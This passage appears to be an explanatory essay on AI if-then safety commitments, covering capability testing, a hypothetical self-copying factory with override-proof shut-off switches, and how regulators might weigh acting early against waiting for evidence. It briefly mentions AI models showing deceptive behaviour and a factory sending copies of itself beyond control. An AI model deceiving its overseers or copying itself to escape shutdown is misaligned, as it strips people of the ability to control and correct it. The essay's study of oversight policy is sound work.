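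Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The most direct test would be to let novices try it, but that is too dangerous. Testers could instead give them similar laboratory work with a harmless germ, or quiz the AI on biology. An AI that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but one that passes may still be unable to do it. A test can also understate an AI's ability, because the AI may do better with different instructions or more tools, or overstate it, because the AI may have memorised similar questions.

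Here is a possible commitment for a physical ability, a factory's ability to copy itself:

- *Test*: every six months, independent inspectors ask the factory to build and start up a new production line with no workers or remote operators. They measure what share of the line, by value, the factory made itself.
- *Threshold*: the dangerous ability is making 95% of the line, but the commitment takes effect at 55%.
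- *Response*: the owner installs shut-off switches that the factory's software can't override, and lets inspectors control deliveries of chips. The factory may not expand until both are in place.

The 40-point gap between 55% and 95% is a safety margin. If the share rises by 10 percentage points every six months and the safeguards take 18 months to install, it could rise 30 points during installation and another 10 between one test and the next.

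Even this margin would be too small if progress sped up to 20 points every six months. A factory could score just under 55% on one test and just under 75% on the next, then pass 95% six months later, a year before the safeguards were ready. The ban on expansion would require the owner to stop building new lines during that year. If the factory had already sent copies of itself elsewhere, somebody would also have to find the copies and shut them down.

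Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks with similar commitments by 2024. The abilities that Karnofsky compares across the three are forms of help with weapons, not physical tasks a robot could do itself. The comparison is more than two years old, so we can't tell from it whether any company's current framework has a threshold for robots. A company that claims to have one should be able to name the test it uses, the score that counts as crossing the threshold, and what it would do in response.

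Tests can also come too late because nobody wrote the commitment in time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should act as if they had written commitments in 2020. It gives deceptive behaviour as one trigger that people might have chosen then, says that AI models have since shown it, and concludes that companies should pause development. But anyone choosing a trigger now already knows which ones AI has passed, which weakens the argument. A commitment is more convincing if people publish it before they know the result.

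### How much evidence should come before rules?

Governments face the same problem of timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with guidance from more than 100 others, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first.

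Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The post on retroactive commitments takes nearly the opposite view and calls for a pause before anyone knows which safeguards are needed.

The two regulators with different views of the factory show why neither position is right in every case. Suppose the study they want takes a year, costs nothing and gives a perfect answer, and that any risk is spread evenly over ten years. The regulator who thinks 0.01% and 5% are equally likely should buy containment now for 1 unit, because waiting for the study has an expected cost of about 3 units, mostly from harm that could occur during the year. The regulator who gives the 5% figure a 1 in 100 chance should wait, because waiting has an expected cost of 0.16 units, compared with 0.6 for never using containment and 1 for buying it now.

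A temporary rule can reduce the cost of acting early. If the first regulator could rent containment for 0.1 units a year and cancel after the study, the expected cost would fall from 1 unit to about 0.6. Putting an expiry date on a rule would have a similar effect and reduce the risk of a bad rule staying in place.

Some rules mainly produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers agree on, recommends that governments set up more reporting by developers of the most advanced AI. For household robots, companies could report how many chores their machines attempt, how many they finish, how often a remote operator steps in and how often someone gets hurt. Such reporting would be much less burdensome than a ban, and it would be useful to people whether or not they expect the robots to arrive soon.

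How long a government can safely wait also depends on the source of the danger. If the danger requires new factories, months of visible construction may come first. If millions of robots are already in people's homes, a software update could give all of them a new ability overnight, so tests and rules would have to come before the update.
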